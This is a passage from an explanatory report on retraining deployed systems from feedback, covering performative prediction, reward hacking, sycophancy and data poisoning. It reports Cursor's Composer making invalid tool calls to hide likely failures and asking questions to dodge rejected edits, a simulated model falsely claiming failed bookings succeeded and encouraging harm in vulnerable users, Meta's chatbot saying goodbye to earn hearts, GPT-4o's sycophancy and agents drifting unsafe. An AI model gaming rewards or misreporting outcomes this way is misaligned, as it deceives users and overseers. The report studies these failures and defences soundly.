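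Adam and colleagues used data from 31,269 intensive-care stays to simulate the worst case, in which every such false alarm leads to the patient's death. About 10% of the patients in the data died, and the initial models wrongly flagged 20% of the survivors. Among 1,000 patients, 100 would die anyway and another 180 would die because of a false alarm, so the next model would train on 280 deaths.

The study compared a model trained on data up to 1997 and then frozen with one updated every year until 2019. The updated model was much better without the feedback loop, but the frozen model was better with it. Among the update methods, taking a single training step on only the newest data made false alarms rise fastest, and refitting on only the past year was also among the worst. Keeping the original training data in every update slowed the rise, because those records predate the model's influence.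 Earlier research on the same hospital had recommended refitting on the past year because it adapted fastest when the hospital changed its record system. The methods that adapt fastest to real changes also learn fastest from the errors the model itself introduces into the data.

In one of these tests, the AUC would not have revealed the problem. As false alarms increased, a logistic regression model predicted higher risks for all patients but ranked them in nearly the same order, so its AUC stayed stable.

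The worst case assumes that doctors always follow the model's predictions. When the simulated doctors sometimes relied on their own judgement, false alarms rose more slowly. *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) also examined what developers can do before release. Choosing the alarm threshold with the best initial F1 score, a common measure that balances missed cases against false alarms, gave a false alarm rate of 19%. A threshold with a slightly lower initial score and a rate of 9% performed better on average after a few years of updates. Simpler models also degraded less than complex ones when false alarms were common, because they were less able to fit the corrupted records. A "silent trial", in which a hospital runs a model without showing anyone its predictions, can't detect error amplification because hidden predictions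 don't affect what doctors do or record.

A model's bias can grow even while its overall accuracy improves. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) trained an image classifier over 90 rounds as its training set grew from 50,000 to 500,000 images. The model itself supplied many of the new labels. When it supplied half of the new labels, accuracy rose by 2.4%, but its tendency to label too many images as dogs also grew. When it supplied 80%, accuracy rose less and the bias grew faster.

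### When repeated retraining settles down

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a general theory of these loops. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it aims to predict. A credit score can be performative, unlike a rain forecast, because a bank that predicts a high risk of default charges more interest, which makes default more likely.

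Their main theorem says when repeated retraining converges, meaning that each new version differs less and less from the one before. It uses these quantities:

- θ is the set of numbers that define the model, and D(θ) is the distribution of cases and outcomes that results when people act on that model.
- ε, the sensitivity, limits how far D(θ) can move for each unit of change in θ. Perdomo and colleagues measure the movement by the earth mover's distance, the least total distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other. For a single yes-or-no outcome this is just the change in its probability.
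- β, the smoothness, limits how fast the gradient of the loss can change as the model or the data change.
- γ, the strong convexity, is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards as θ changes.

If ε < γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable point, a model that retraining on its own results would leave unchanged. Changing the model by one unit moves the data by at most ε, which changes the gradient by at most εβ. Because the loss curves by at least γ, the best model for the new data moves by at most εβ/γ. This ratio is below 1 under the starting condition, so each round of retraining brings the model closer to the stable point. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) restates the result as a bound on the distance after t rounds, which is at most (εβ/γ)ᵗ times the starting distance. Ten rounds reduce the distance about a thousandfold if the ratio is 0.5, but only to about a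 third if it is 0.9.

For a single risk estimate trained on Brier scores, β and γ are both 2, so ε has to be below 1. With graded treatment in the kidney example, ε is 0.75 and the score settles. Treating everyone who scores above 20% makes the risk jump by 30 points at that threshold, so no finite ε describes it, and the score alternates forever.

*Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives a simple example of a self-reinforcing loop, in which the outcome equals 1 + εθ. When β = γ, each retrained model predicts the last outcome. Starting from 0, the predictions with ε = 0.5 are 1, 1.5 and 1.75, approaching 2. With ε = 2, they are 1, 3, 7 and 15, and they keep growing. Gradient descent also diverges in this second case, whatever its step size, so smaller updates don't help. Smaller updates do help when the loop alternates. For example, with a gain of 0.5, the graded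 kidney score comes within half a point of 23% after two updates.

The theorem's conditions are strict. With finite data, the proven limit for full retraining tightens to γ/(2β), and the number of outcomes needed per round grows exponentially with the number of features describing each case. Like the regret bounds, the theorem doesn't cover updates to the weights of a large neural network. It also assumes that a given model produces the same distribution of outcomes whenever it is deployed. This excludes changes in the world that the model didn't cause, which are why teams want to update.

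A stable point does not always give the most accurate forecasts. In a version of Perdomo and colleagues' coin example, an event has a 70% chance of happening, plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. The stable forecast is 75%, since announcing 75% makes the chance exactly 75%. But a forecast of 83% earns a slightly better Brier score (0.183 against 0.188, where lower is better). It overstates the chance, which rises only to about 77%, but it also makes the event more certain and so easier to predict. Developers who optimise for accuracy in this setting therefore reward the system for influencing people.

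Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models lie close together when ε is small relative to γ and the loss isn't too sensitive to the data. For larger ε, they can be very far apart. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a problem in which, for any ε between γ/(2β) and γ/β, retraining reliably converges to the model with the highest loss of any model.

### What the remedies cost

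Waiting deals with late outcomes, but not with missing ones or ones the system has changed. A lender will never see whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, and a treated patient's outcome will always reflect the treatment.

A holdout group gives the most direct evidence about what happens without the system. The hospital picks a random share of patients and doesn't show their scores to doctors. Suppose 1,000 patients a year have a 40% risk of kidney failure, which treatment would cut to 10%. If the hospital holds out 5% of them and doctors treat none of those 50 patients, about 15 more will develop kidney failure each year. The estimate of the untreated risk would have a standard error of about seven percentage points. Halving that error would take four times as many patients and lead to about 60 extra cases. A similar holdout for an advertising system would lose only a few sales,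 so the method is easiest to justify where a bad update would do the least harm.

Lenders can randomise decisions instead. If a lender approves, at random, 50 of every 1,000 applicants it would normally refuse, and counts each of those loans twenty times in training, its data represent the refused group fairly, though with more noise. At a 30% default rate, about 15 of the 50 loans would go bad. If the true rate is only 10%, the lender learns that it has been turning away good customers. Adam and colleagues (2020) argue that randomised decisions wouldn't be acceptable in a clinic, however, because two similar patients could get different recommendations and clinicians would stop trusting the model.

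Causal adjustment avoids experimenting on anyone. The team records who received treatment and estimates what would have happened without it. An observed risk of 10% among treated patients implies an untreated risk of 40% if treatment removes three quarters of the risk, but only 20% if it removes half, and the outcomes alone can't show which is right. The estimate also goes wrong if doctors choose whom to treat for reasons missing from the records. Liley and colleagues propose causal modelling, holdout sets and controlled interventions, but Adam and colleagues (2022) consider some of these proposals impractical because they require a model of the interventions.

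An easier option is to leave suspect cases out of the training data. In the 2020 simulation, dropping every flagged patient worked almost as well as knowing which records were wrong. But the model then gets almost no new data about high-risk patients, much as the lender gets almost none about the applicants it refuses. Colacci and colleagues dropped only the flagged patients who did not deteriorate, and found that this may reduce the contamination. However, every flagged patient left in the data then has a bad outcome, which is the same distortion as counting only the questions that have resolved early. Vaid and colleagues found that neither removing patients whose care a prediction had changed nor adding a marker for them fully restored performance.

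All of these adjustments are easier if the team knows which predictions changed a decision. Without that record, a hospital may have to discard the data on every flagged patient, including those whose doctors ignored the score. Mount Sinai's announcement of the study, *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, recommends that health systems promptly start tracking the people affected by predictions. Doctors can seldom tell months later whether a score or their own judgement led to a treatment, so a hospital must start these records when it first deploys the model.

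## When better scores come with worse behaviour

The fourth premise of the argument for frequent updating is that a system that scores better on outcomes is a better system. This is nearly true of forecasters, because the Brier score rewards honest probabilities as long as the forecasts don't influence events. Most deployed systems don't forecast, so their makers rely on a proxy reward, a measurable signal that stands in for what they want. For example, they use kept edits as a proxy for good code and thumbs-up ratings as a proxy for helpful answers, but giving a helpful answer isn't always the easiest way to earn a thumbs-up.

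Better scores can come with worse behaviour in two ways. The system can learn to earn the proxy reward in a way its makers didn't want, which researchers call reward hacking. Or it can improve as its makers intended while some other behaviour, which nobody scored, changes as a side effect. This is a form of model drift.

### Composer's two shortcuts

Composer is Cursor's coding model, which edits files and runs commands for its users. As Jackson and colleagues described it in March 2026, Cursor updates Composer in a repeating cycle:

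1. Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of words) from users' sessions with the current version.
2. It converts the users' reactions into rewards.
3. It trains the model on those rewards.
4. It runs the new version through a set of tests and releases it if nothing has got significantly worse.

The cycle takes about five hours. The rewards are noisy, so each update needs a large batch. In a live test of Composer 1.5, edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Responses also came 10.3% faster.

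Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad rewards during training. The first involved tool calls, the commands it uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Suppose it gets 70 easy tasks, of which it completes 90%, and 30 hard ones, of which it completes 20%. It completes 69 of the 100, a success rate of 69%. If it makes an invalid call on every hard task, it completes only 63, but its recorded success rate rises to 90% because the hard tasks are discarded. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

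The second shortcut was to ask questions instead of editing code. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and Composer received no penalty for code it didn't write. Suppose a kept edit earns 1 point, a rejected edit loses 1 and a question earns 0. Asking then earns more on average than editing whenever the user is more likely to reject the edit than keep it. Cursor wants Composer to ask about ambiguous requests, but because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed. Jackson and colleagues say that the editing rate would have dropped steeply if they hadn't noticed the trend and changed the reward.

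This shortcut could also have improved one of the live-test results. If a model replaces its riskiest edits with questions, users will keep a larger share of the edits it still makes, even if the code is no better. Jackson and colleagues don't say whether the test came before or after the fix.

### Faults that users do not notice

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with when real users supply the feedback. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, but people with work to finish are less forgiving, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report". In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano says that models can sometimes recognise a fake environment and try tricks there that they don't use in production.

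The argument holds for faults that users notice and penalise. But Jackson and colleagues caught the question-asking shortcut through monitoring, and if it annoyed users, that did not lower the reward enough to stop it. Jackson and colleagues also write that if the reward truly captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition. That is true, but it assumes the fourth premise instead of supporting it.

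In an earlier experiment, described in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a model with 8 billion parameters on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the user asked for a booking, such as a flight, and the booking tool returned an error that only the model could see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned this error, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. The researchers then used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The lying stopped, but the first model learned to talk users out of the trip instead, which is harder to detect.

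In another setting, users talked to the model as they would to a therapist, and some rewarded it for encouraging harmful behaviour such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to recognise them and encourage the harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Only about 20 in 1,000 conversations would show the problem, so an average over all users would barely change. Adding standard safety examples, even up to 75% of the training data, did little to prevent the problem.

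Because Williams and colleagues wrote the simulated users' instructions so that some would reward bad advice, their experiment doesn't show how common such users are. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) later analysed over 500,000 rated interactions between real users and Anthropic's assistant Claude. It looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, for example by confirming a conspiracy theory or scripting every message to a partner. Severe cases made up fewer than one in 1,000 conversations in a separate sample of ordinary use. But among the rated interactions, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

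Sharma and colleagues also found a smaller group of conversations in which the distortion seemed to have happened. Ratings were above average when users had apparently adopted a false belief, but well below average when users had acted against their own values or judgement, which they often said they regretted. Because users penalised only the harm they recognised, their ratings would miss some of a model's faults. The comparison is limited because each rating covers a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better answer.

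A broader reward can remove much of the bad incentive. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which predicts which answers people prefer, that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used it to choose the best of up to 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to tempt Claude into disempowering users. Choosing answers this way didn't change the rate of disempowering answers much. That result is better than raw thumbs-up ratings would suggest, but the method wouldn't correct a model that already tended to disempower users.

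### Hearts and goodbyes at Meta

Meta has tested this kind of training on real users. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the heart emoji that people can attach to the Meta AI chatbot's replies. Only about 0.1% of replies get one, so they trained a model to predict which replies would. Its predictions correlated at 0.95 with the actual change in hearts across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of which Meta had directly trained to earn hearts. They then added the predicted hearts to existing rewards for helpfulness and safety, and compared three versions on at least a million prompts each:

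| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely to get one. The model trained with the most weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to users who hadn't finished. Per million replies, it received about 280 more hearts than the baseline, and about 21,000 more of its replies contained "bye". Both versions trained on hearts asked roughly half as many follow-up questions and scored worse on safety.

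The heart predictor worked, because hearts did increase. But hearts became a worse guide to good conversations once the chatbot had learned other ways to earn them. The 0.95 correlation could not have revealed this, because Meta measured it on versions that were not rewarded for earning hearts. The team tried several weights and considers 0.1 a healthy balance, but a team that updated the chatbot every few hours might have to keep checking that the balance still held.

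### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure of this kind affected ChatGPT, a much larger service. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people a week were using it when the company released an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

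The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data. One change added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users to the rewards. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

OpenAI had warning signs before the release. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, draw on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. They report that OpenAI tried several candidate versions on a small share of users, who preferred the one staff called HH and were more likely to return to it daily. HH also did well in offline tests. But a member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said the team had found that HH "felt off" because it was too eager to validate users and prolong the conversation. OpenAI released HH despite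 the team's finding.

Users complained immediately, and by Sunday 27 April the company had decided on the rollback described earlier.

OpenAI blames the combination of changes. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have contributed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, however, report that OpenAI's teams traced the fault to giving too much weight to conversations that users liked. Both accounts could be right. Retraining the model without the thumbs signal would show how much that signal contributed, but OpenAI doesn't report such a test.

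This case is better evidence about proxy rewards than about frequent updates. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, each combining many separately tested changes, rather than running a loop like Cursor's. A daily loop with the same rewards might have produced the same behaviour in smaller steps, which users would have been less likely to notice.

The version that OpenAI restored makes this more plausible. That version, from late March, was also sycophantic, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. But OpenAI withdrew only the later, more extreme one and went back to the March version to keep its gains in mathematics, science and coding.

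### Habits that spread

A reward can also change behaviour in situations where nobody applied it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example. OpenAI had used a reward for playful language to train ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, this reward favoured answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". During training, mentions of these creatures rose by almost the same proportion in answers without the Nerdy instructions as in answers with them.

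A reward normally applies to a whole answer, so training reinforces everything in a successful answer, including a stray mention of goblins. OpenAI also used some of the model's answers as examples for later training, which strengthened the tendency to mention them. Its staff first measured the problem in November 2025, but by the time they found the cause, GPT-5.5 was already in training and had developed the same tendency.

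The same problem is worse for agents. Cursor reports that a single attempt at a task can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, which makes it hard to tell which steps deserve the reward. To address this, Cursor added written feedback to the training of Composer 2.5.

Noise alone can also make unscored behaviours drift, because later outcomes don't correct them as they tend to correct scored ones. If each update moves the share of requests that a model refuses by 0.2 percentage points in a random direction, the typical net movement after n updates is 0.2 × √n points. That is 2 points after 100 updates and about 8 points after a year of updates every five hours. Twelve monthly updates would cause about the same drift if each moved the share by 2.4 points. If a biased reward pushed every 0.2-point update in the same direction, 100 updates would move the share by 20 points.

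*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar model by Lam and colleagues, in which more varied experiences make an agent drift faster. Their simulated agents had changed significantly after about 1,000 interactions, though the survey gives this only as a rough estimate. It also says that such drift may cause no detectable anomaly at any single step. Developers therefore need to compare each new version with both the frozen model and the previous version.

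### Forgetting

Training a model on a new task can make it worse at old ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. How much the model forgets depends heavily on the training method. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce example answers, while reinforcement learning rewards answers the model wrote itself.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, using either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning, and then tested it on unrelated skills. With reinforcement learning, the model improved on the new task and kept nearly all of its old abilities. With supervised fine-tuning, it reached similar accuracy on the new task only with substantial losses in its old abilities. A 7-billion-parameter robot-control model showed the same pattern.

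The best predictor of forgetting was how far a model's answers on the new task had moved from the original model's. Shenfeld and colleagues measured this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p₀(y) ln(p₀(y)/p(y)), where p₀(y) is the original model's probability of giving answer y and p(y) is the trained model's. Suppose a question has two correct answers, A and B:

| Model | Answer A | Answer B | Wrong answers | KL divergence |
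|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| After reinforcement learning | 73.5% | 24.5% | 2% | 0.30 |
| After copying examples that all give B | 1% | 97% | 2% | 2.60 |

Both trained models are right 98% of the time, but the second has diverged almost nine times as far from the original. Reinforcement learning rewards A and B equally, so it doesn't favour replacing one with the other. This divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in the language models. Supervised fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when the example answers were chosen to keep the divergence as small as possible.

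Training a model on example answers can make it forget what it had learned, even when all the answers are correct. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows in a simplified mathematical model that supervised fine-tuning fits the style of the examples as well as their content, and that fitting the style can disturb predictions learned earlier.

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) confirmed the difference between the two methods on models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The difference came mainly from whether a model learned from its own current answers. Supervised fine-tuning on the original model's correct answers still caused a lot of forgetting, but having the model write new examples before each pass through the data reduced it substantially. This favours frequent updating, because the feedback then covers answers closer to those the current model would give.

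These experiments each trained a model on one task and rewarded success that a program could check, so they don't show what hundreds of updates on users' reactions would do. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026) comes closer to deployment by comparing agents that learn from deployment feedback with the frozen agent, on their own tasks and on seven tests of general ability. Preserving old skills doesn't protect a model from a bad reward. OpenAI used reinforcement learning for both the GPT-4o update and the Nerdy personality.

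### Agents that become less safe with experience

A model can also lose its safety training. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested models that had trained themselves by inventing and solving coding problems. All of them gave more unsafe answers afterwards, although the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. Safety declined gradually during a 200-step run in which the researchers measured it every ten steps. Chen and colleagues found no noticeable loss from reinforcement learning on two safety tests, so the decline probably depends on how the training is set up.

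Agents can become less safe even if their weights never change. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent with 480 billion parameters work through a set of software problems three times and write down useful strategies. Its refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% without these notes to 54.4% with them, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

A single outcome can also cause a sudden change. In another experiment, a customer-service agent stored its past conversations and users' ratings over 100 rounds. Its behaviour was stable until about round 60, when it became much less safe. Shao and colleagues tested it on the same ten requests every ten rounds, so they could look for the cause in the rounds just before the change. The agent had given a refund in response to an unreasonable request and received a high rating, and from then on it associated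 refunds with good ratings. It overreacted to one rating, which was also a poor proxy, because a customer's satisfaction with an undeserved refund is weak evidence of whether the company should have paid it.

*Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) reports a similar result in test environments where breaking a rule sometimes pays off. Agents that followed the rules at first moved towards breaking them as they gained experience, and bad strategies spread between agents. Existing alignment methods based on reinforcement learning gave only limited protection. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes the safety implications of agents that learn from stored experience as "largely unexplored".

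The remedies that Shao and colleagues tried only partly worked. Telling the coding agent to treat its notes as references and make its own decisions raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. Additional safety training raised one self-trained model's share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, also below its starting level.

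## How adversaries can steer a system through its feedback

The fifth premise of the argument for frequent updating is that no attacker controls enough of the outcomes to steer the system. Poisoning means deliberately supplying feedback that pushes a learning system towards behaviour the attacker wants. Noise also makes some feedback misleading, but its errors go in both directions and mostly cancel out over many outcomes, whereas an attacker chooses which outcomes to corrupt and pushes them all the same way. Collecting more feedback doesn't reduce the effect of poisoning if the attacker's share stays the same.

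Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016, is the best-known early case. Users set out to make it post racist and abusive messages, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day. Some of the worst posts only repeated what a user had told Tay to say, so we can't easily tell how much of its behaviour came from learning. There is clearer evidence from research on spam filters, where Nelson and colleagues showed in 2008 that someone who controlled 1% of a filter's training messages could make it block so much legitimate mail that it became useless.

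### False reports and altered events

An attacker can falsify the report of an outcome or change the outcome itself. Most of the recent cases come from prediction markets, where someone can win a bet by altering one result. The people involved seem to have wanted money, not influence over AI systems. But Afifi and colleagues trained their forecasting model on questions from one such market, Polymarket, so a manipulated result can end up in a model's training data.

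In November 2025, someone edited a map of the war in Ukraine to show a Russian advance on the town of Myrnohrad. The Institute for the Study of War produces the map, and Polymarket uses it to settle bets on the war. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* reports that the advance vanished from the map after a related bet resolved. According to Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout*, bettors had put $1.3 million into the market, and a few stood to make returns of up to 33,000%. The institute said it had not approved the edit.

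A model that took its outcome from Polymarket would have learned that Russia had captured the town, while one that checked the map a day later would not. The Institute for the Study of War's *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* says the map now carries a note while staff are editing it and another when the day's changes are final. Waiting for the second note would avoid this kind of error but delay the feedback slightly.

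In a suspected case of tampering in Paris, a weather station at Charles de Gaulle Airport recorded a sudden rise in temperature on 15 April 2026, and a Polymarket trader who had bet $119 on a warm day made a profit of $21,398. NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reports that the bet was 20 times the trader's usual size and that no other station in the area recorded the rise. The French weather service inspected the station and filed a complaint for tampering, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). In late April, the police were still investigating the cause.

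Other bettors have tried to change a news report. In *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket*, Fabian, a military correspondent for the Times of Israel, describes death threats from people who wanted him to rewrite a story about an Iranian missile. The story was relevant to whether a missile had struck Israel on 10 March 2026. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), one sender gave him 90 minutes to "update the lie".

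In all three cases, a second source could expose a false report. That check fails when someone changes the event itself, because every honest source will report the changed event. Anyone who personally decides an outcome can do this. Kalshi, another prediction market, therefore bans people from trading on events they have any influence over, and has fined two political candidates for betting on their own candidacies.

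Former US congressman George Santos bet in a prediction market on whether he would attend the State of the Union address in February 2026. Akin Gump's *CFTC Targets George Santos for Manipulative Trading* (2026) describes how he bought "yes" contracts, posted a question about which suit to wear, and sold after the price rose. He later bet on "no" and took a profit after posting that he was watching the speech at an airport. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates these markets in the US, fined him and made him give up his profits, a total of about $35,000. It was the commission's first manipulation case in a prediction market.

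Foley & Lardner's *CFTC Enforcement Brings Another Event Contracts Case* (2026) notes that the commission described the event as one that Santos "controlled". The commission found that his misleading posts moved the price, but it did not find that he missed the speech to win a bet. The case is still relevant to systems that learn from market prices when real outcomes take too long to arrive, because this contract's price rose and fell for three days with the posts of someone who was trading it.

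### What a small share of false outcomes does

The earlier forecaster learns from fifty outcomes a day, all for events that it correctly gives a 70% chance. If an attacker controls five of the fifty and always reports "no", those five reports are 70 points too low on average, so the average of all fifty falls by a tenth of 70, or 7 points. In general, an attacker who shifts a fraction φ of the outcomes by an average of b eventually shifts a running average by φb, whatever the gain.

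The gain determines only how fast this happens. After n updates with a gain of K, the forecast has moved by φb × (1 − (1 − K)ⁿ). For the 7-point attack, this gives:

| Gain | Shift after 1 update | After 10 updates | After 30 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 points | 0.7 points | 1.8 points |
| 0.074 | 0.5 points | 3.8 points | 6.3 points |
| 0.3 | 2.1 points | 6.8 points | 7.0 points |
| 1 | 7.0 points | 7.0 points | 7.0 points |

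With a gain of 0.074, the best value for this forecaster before rounding, about 54% of the shift happens within ten updates. Small steps therefore give a team time to notice an attack, but how much time depends on the schedule. Ten updates take ten days if the team updates daily and about two days if it updates every five hours. Small steps also make the damage last longer, because the error fades just as slowly once the attack stops.

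The attack is hard to detect from one day's data, because the noise in a daily average is 6.5 points and a 7-point drop could easily be chance. Averaging over ten days reduces the noise to about 2 points, which makes a sustained 7-point drop detectable.

The team then has to decide whether the world has changed or someone is reporting false outcomes. Running the frozen model on the same questions helps to separate world change from model drift, but it can't separate world change from false outcomes. The team scores the frozen model on the false outcomes too, so its scores also get worse, and the team would wrongly conclude that the world has changed. A better check is to score both the frozen and the updated model on outcomes from a source that the attacker can't reach.

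A patient attacker can falsify very few outcomes at first and gradually add more, so that each day's shift is no larger than normal variation. In 2009, Rubinstein and colleagues studied this strategy, which they called a "boiling frog" attack, on regularly retrained systems that detect unusual network traffic. Each retraining makes the detector treat slightly stranger traffic as normal, until it no longer flags traffic that it would have flagged before the attack.

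### Caps and medians

A team can limit the damage by changing how it averages outcomes. Glahn's 20°F cap on any one observation's error was meant for broken thermometers, but it works equally well against someone who deliberately heats one. A median limits the damage further, because it depends on how the readings rank and not on how extreme they are.

The table compares the methods for a team that corrects its temperature forecasts using many weather stations. The differences between honest readings and the forecast average zero, with a standard deviation of 5°F. The attacker's stations all read 50°F above the forecast.

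| Share of stations the attacker controls | Shift in the mean | Shift with a 20°F cap | Shift in the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.0°F | 0.4°F | 0.1°F |
| 10% | 5.0°F | 2.0°F | 0.7°F |
| 40% | 20.0°F | 8.0°F | 4.8°F |

Raising the false readings from 50°F to 500°F would make the mean ten times worse without affecting the other two columns. But an attacker who controls more than half the stations can move the median anywhere.

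In Paris, taking the median of nearby stations would have filtered out the rise at the airport. Polymarket instead switched to a single sensor at another airport, Le Bourget. Gil (2026) reports in *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co* that Kalshi will verify outcomes for some of its weather markets with data from The Weather Company. Gil points out that people have very little control over the weather but may have much more over a thermometer.

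Averaging over time is another defence. Polymarket now settles its markets on seven cryptocurrencies using a time-weighted average price, according to *Polymarket ajuste la résolution des marchés de crypto-monnaies pour contrer la manipulation* (Carter, 2026). If a trader pushes a price up by $300 for one minute of a 30-minute window, the average rises by only $10, while a market that settled on the price in that minute would be wrong by $300.

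None of this works directly on yes-or-no outcomes, because a false "no" looks the same as a true one. The team can instead average the outcomes from each source and take the median of those averages. With 11 sources that each report 100 outcomes, two hostile sources that always report "no" would lower the overall mean from 70% to about 57%, but the median only to about 69%. The defence fails if the attacker can easily create new sources, as with user accounts, or can corrupt a few outcomes from every source.

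Robust averages also discount accurate readings that only a few sources report. If a real change in the climate appeared first at two of the 11 sources, the median would barely reflect it. When nobody is attacking, a median of normally distributed readings needs about 57% more data than a mean to be equally precise.

### Corruption budgets

Researchers have also worked out how much harm a given amount of corrupted feedback can do to a system that repeatedly picks one of several options. The system gets bandit feedback, meaning it sees only the reward for the option it picked. One example is a system that picks which ad to show. A competitor's bots can make an ad look unpopular by searching for terms that trigger it and then not clicking on it.

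Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, measure the attack with a corruption budget C. Every reward lies between 0 and 1. If rₜ(a) is the true reward for option a in round t and r̃ₜ(a) is the reward after the attacker has altered it, then over all rounds

Σ max over a of |r̃ₜ(a) − rₜ(a)| ≤ C

Turning a click into a non-click uses one unit of the budget C, so C is roughly the number of rounds the attacker can falsify completely.

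Some standard methods are extremely fragile. One tries all the options in turn and permanently drops any that looks clearly worse than another. In a run of a million rounds with two options whose average rewards differ by 0.2, dropping the worse one takes a few hundred tries, ignoring constant factors. An attacker who corrupts those early tries can get the better option dropped instead. The learner never tries it again, so it loses an average of 0.2 in each remaining round, or almost 200,000 in total.

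Lykouris and colleagues defend against this by running several copies of the learner at different speeds. The slow copies learn from a small random sample of rounds, so they receive only a small part of the corruption, and they can overrule the fast ones. The learner doesn't need to know C in advance. Its extra regret grows in proportion to C, and Lykouris and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this if its regret grows only logarithmically when there is no attack.

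An earlier regret bound multiplies the ordinary regret by both the number of options and the adversary's corruption budget, C. In *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019) instead add the product of C and the number of options to the ordinary regret. With ten options, nine of them worse than the best by 0.1, and a budget of 100, the earlier bound is 90,000 and the newer one is 1,090, ignoring constants and logarithms.

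Their method never drops an option for good. It works in stages of increasing length. In each stage, it tries every apparently bad option a few times and evaluates all options using only data from the previous stage. An early attack therefore loses its influence as the learner collects new evidence.

The constants are large enough to matter in practice. With ten options, a million rounds and a 1% chance of failure, the first stage alone would take about 120,000 rounds, which is over a year of outcomes at FutureWorld's rate of 320 a day. The theory also assumes that the true average rewards never change, so its guarantees don't cover a team that updates because the world is changing. Such a team would have to tell an attack from a real change.

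### Why rare topics are easy to capture

An attacker can have a large effect with few ratings by concentrating them on one topic. If a chatbot receives 100,000 ratings a month, 40 of them about a small charity, an attacker who adds 60 hostile ratings supplies only 0.06% of the total but 60% of those about the charity. The bounds above limit the total loss over all decisions, so a system can satisfy them and still be wrong about the charity every time. Checking a random sample of 1,000 conversations could also miss the problem, because the sample would probably include at most one that mentions the charity.

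Most users rarely give feedback, which increases an attacker's influence. At the Meta AI chatbot's rate of about 1,000 hearts per million replies, an attacker who added 200 hearts would supply a sixth of the new total.

### Votes that change a model's answers

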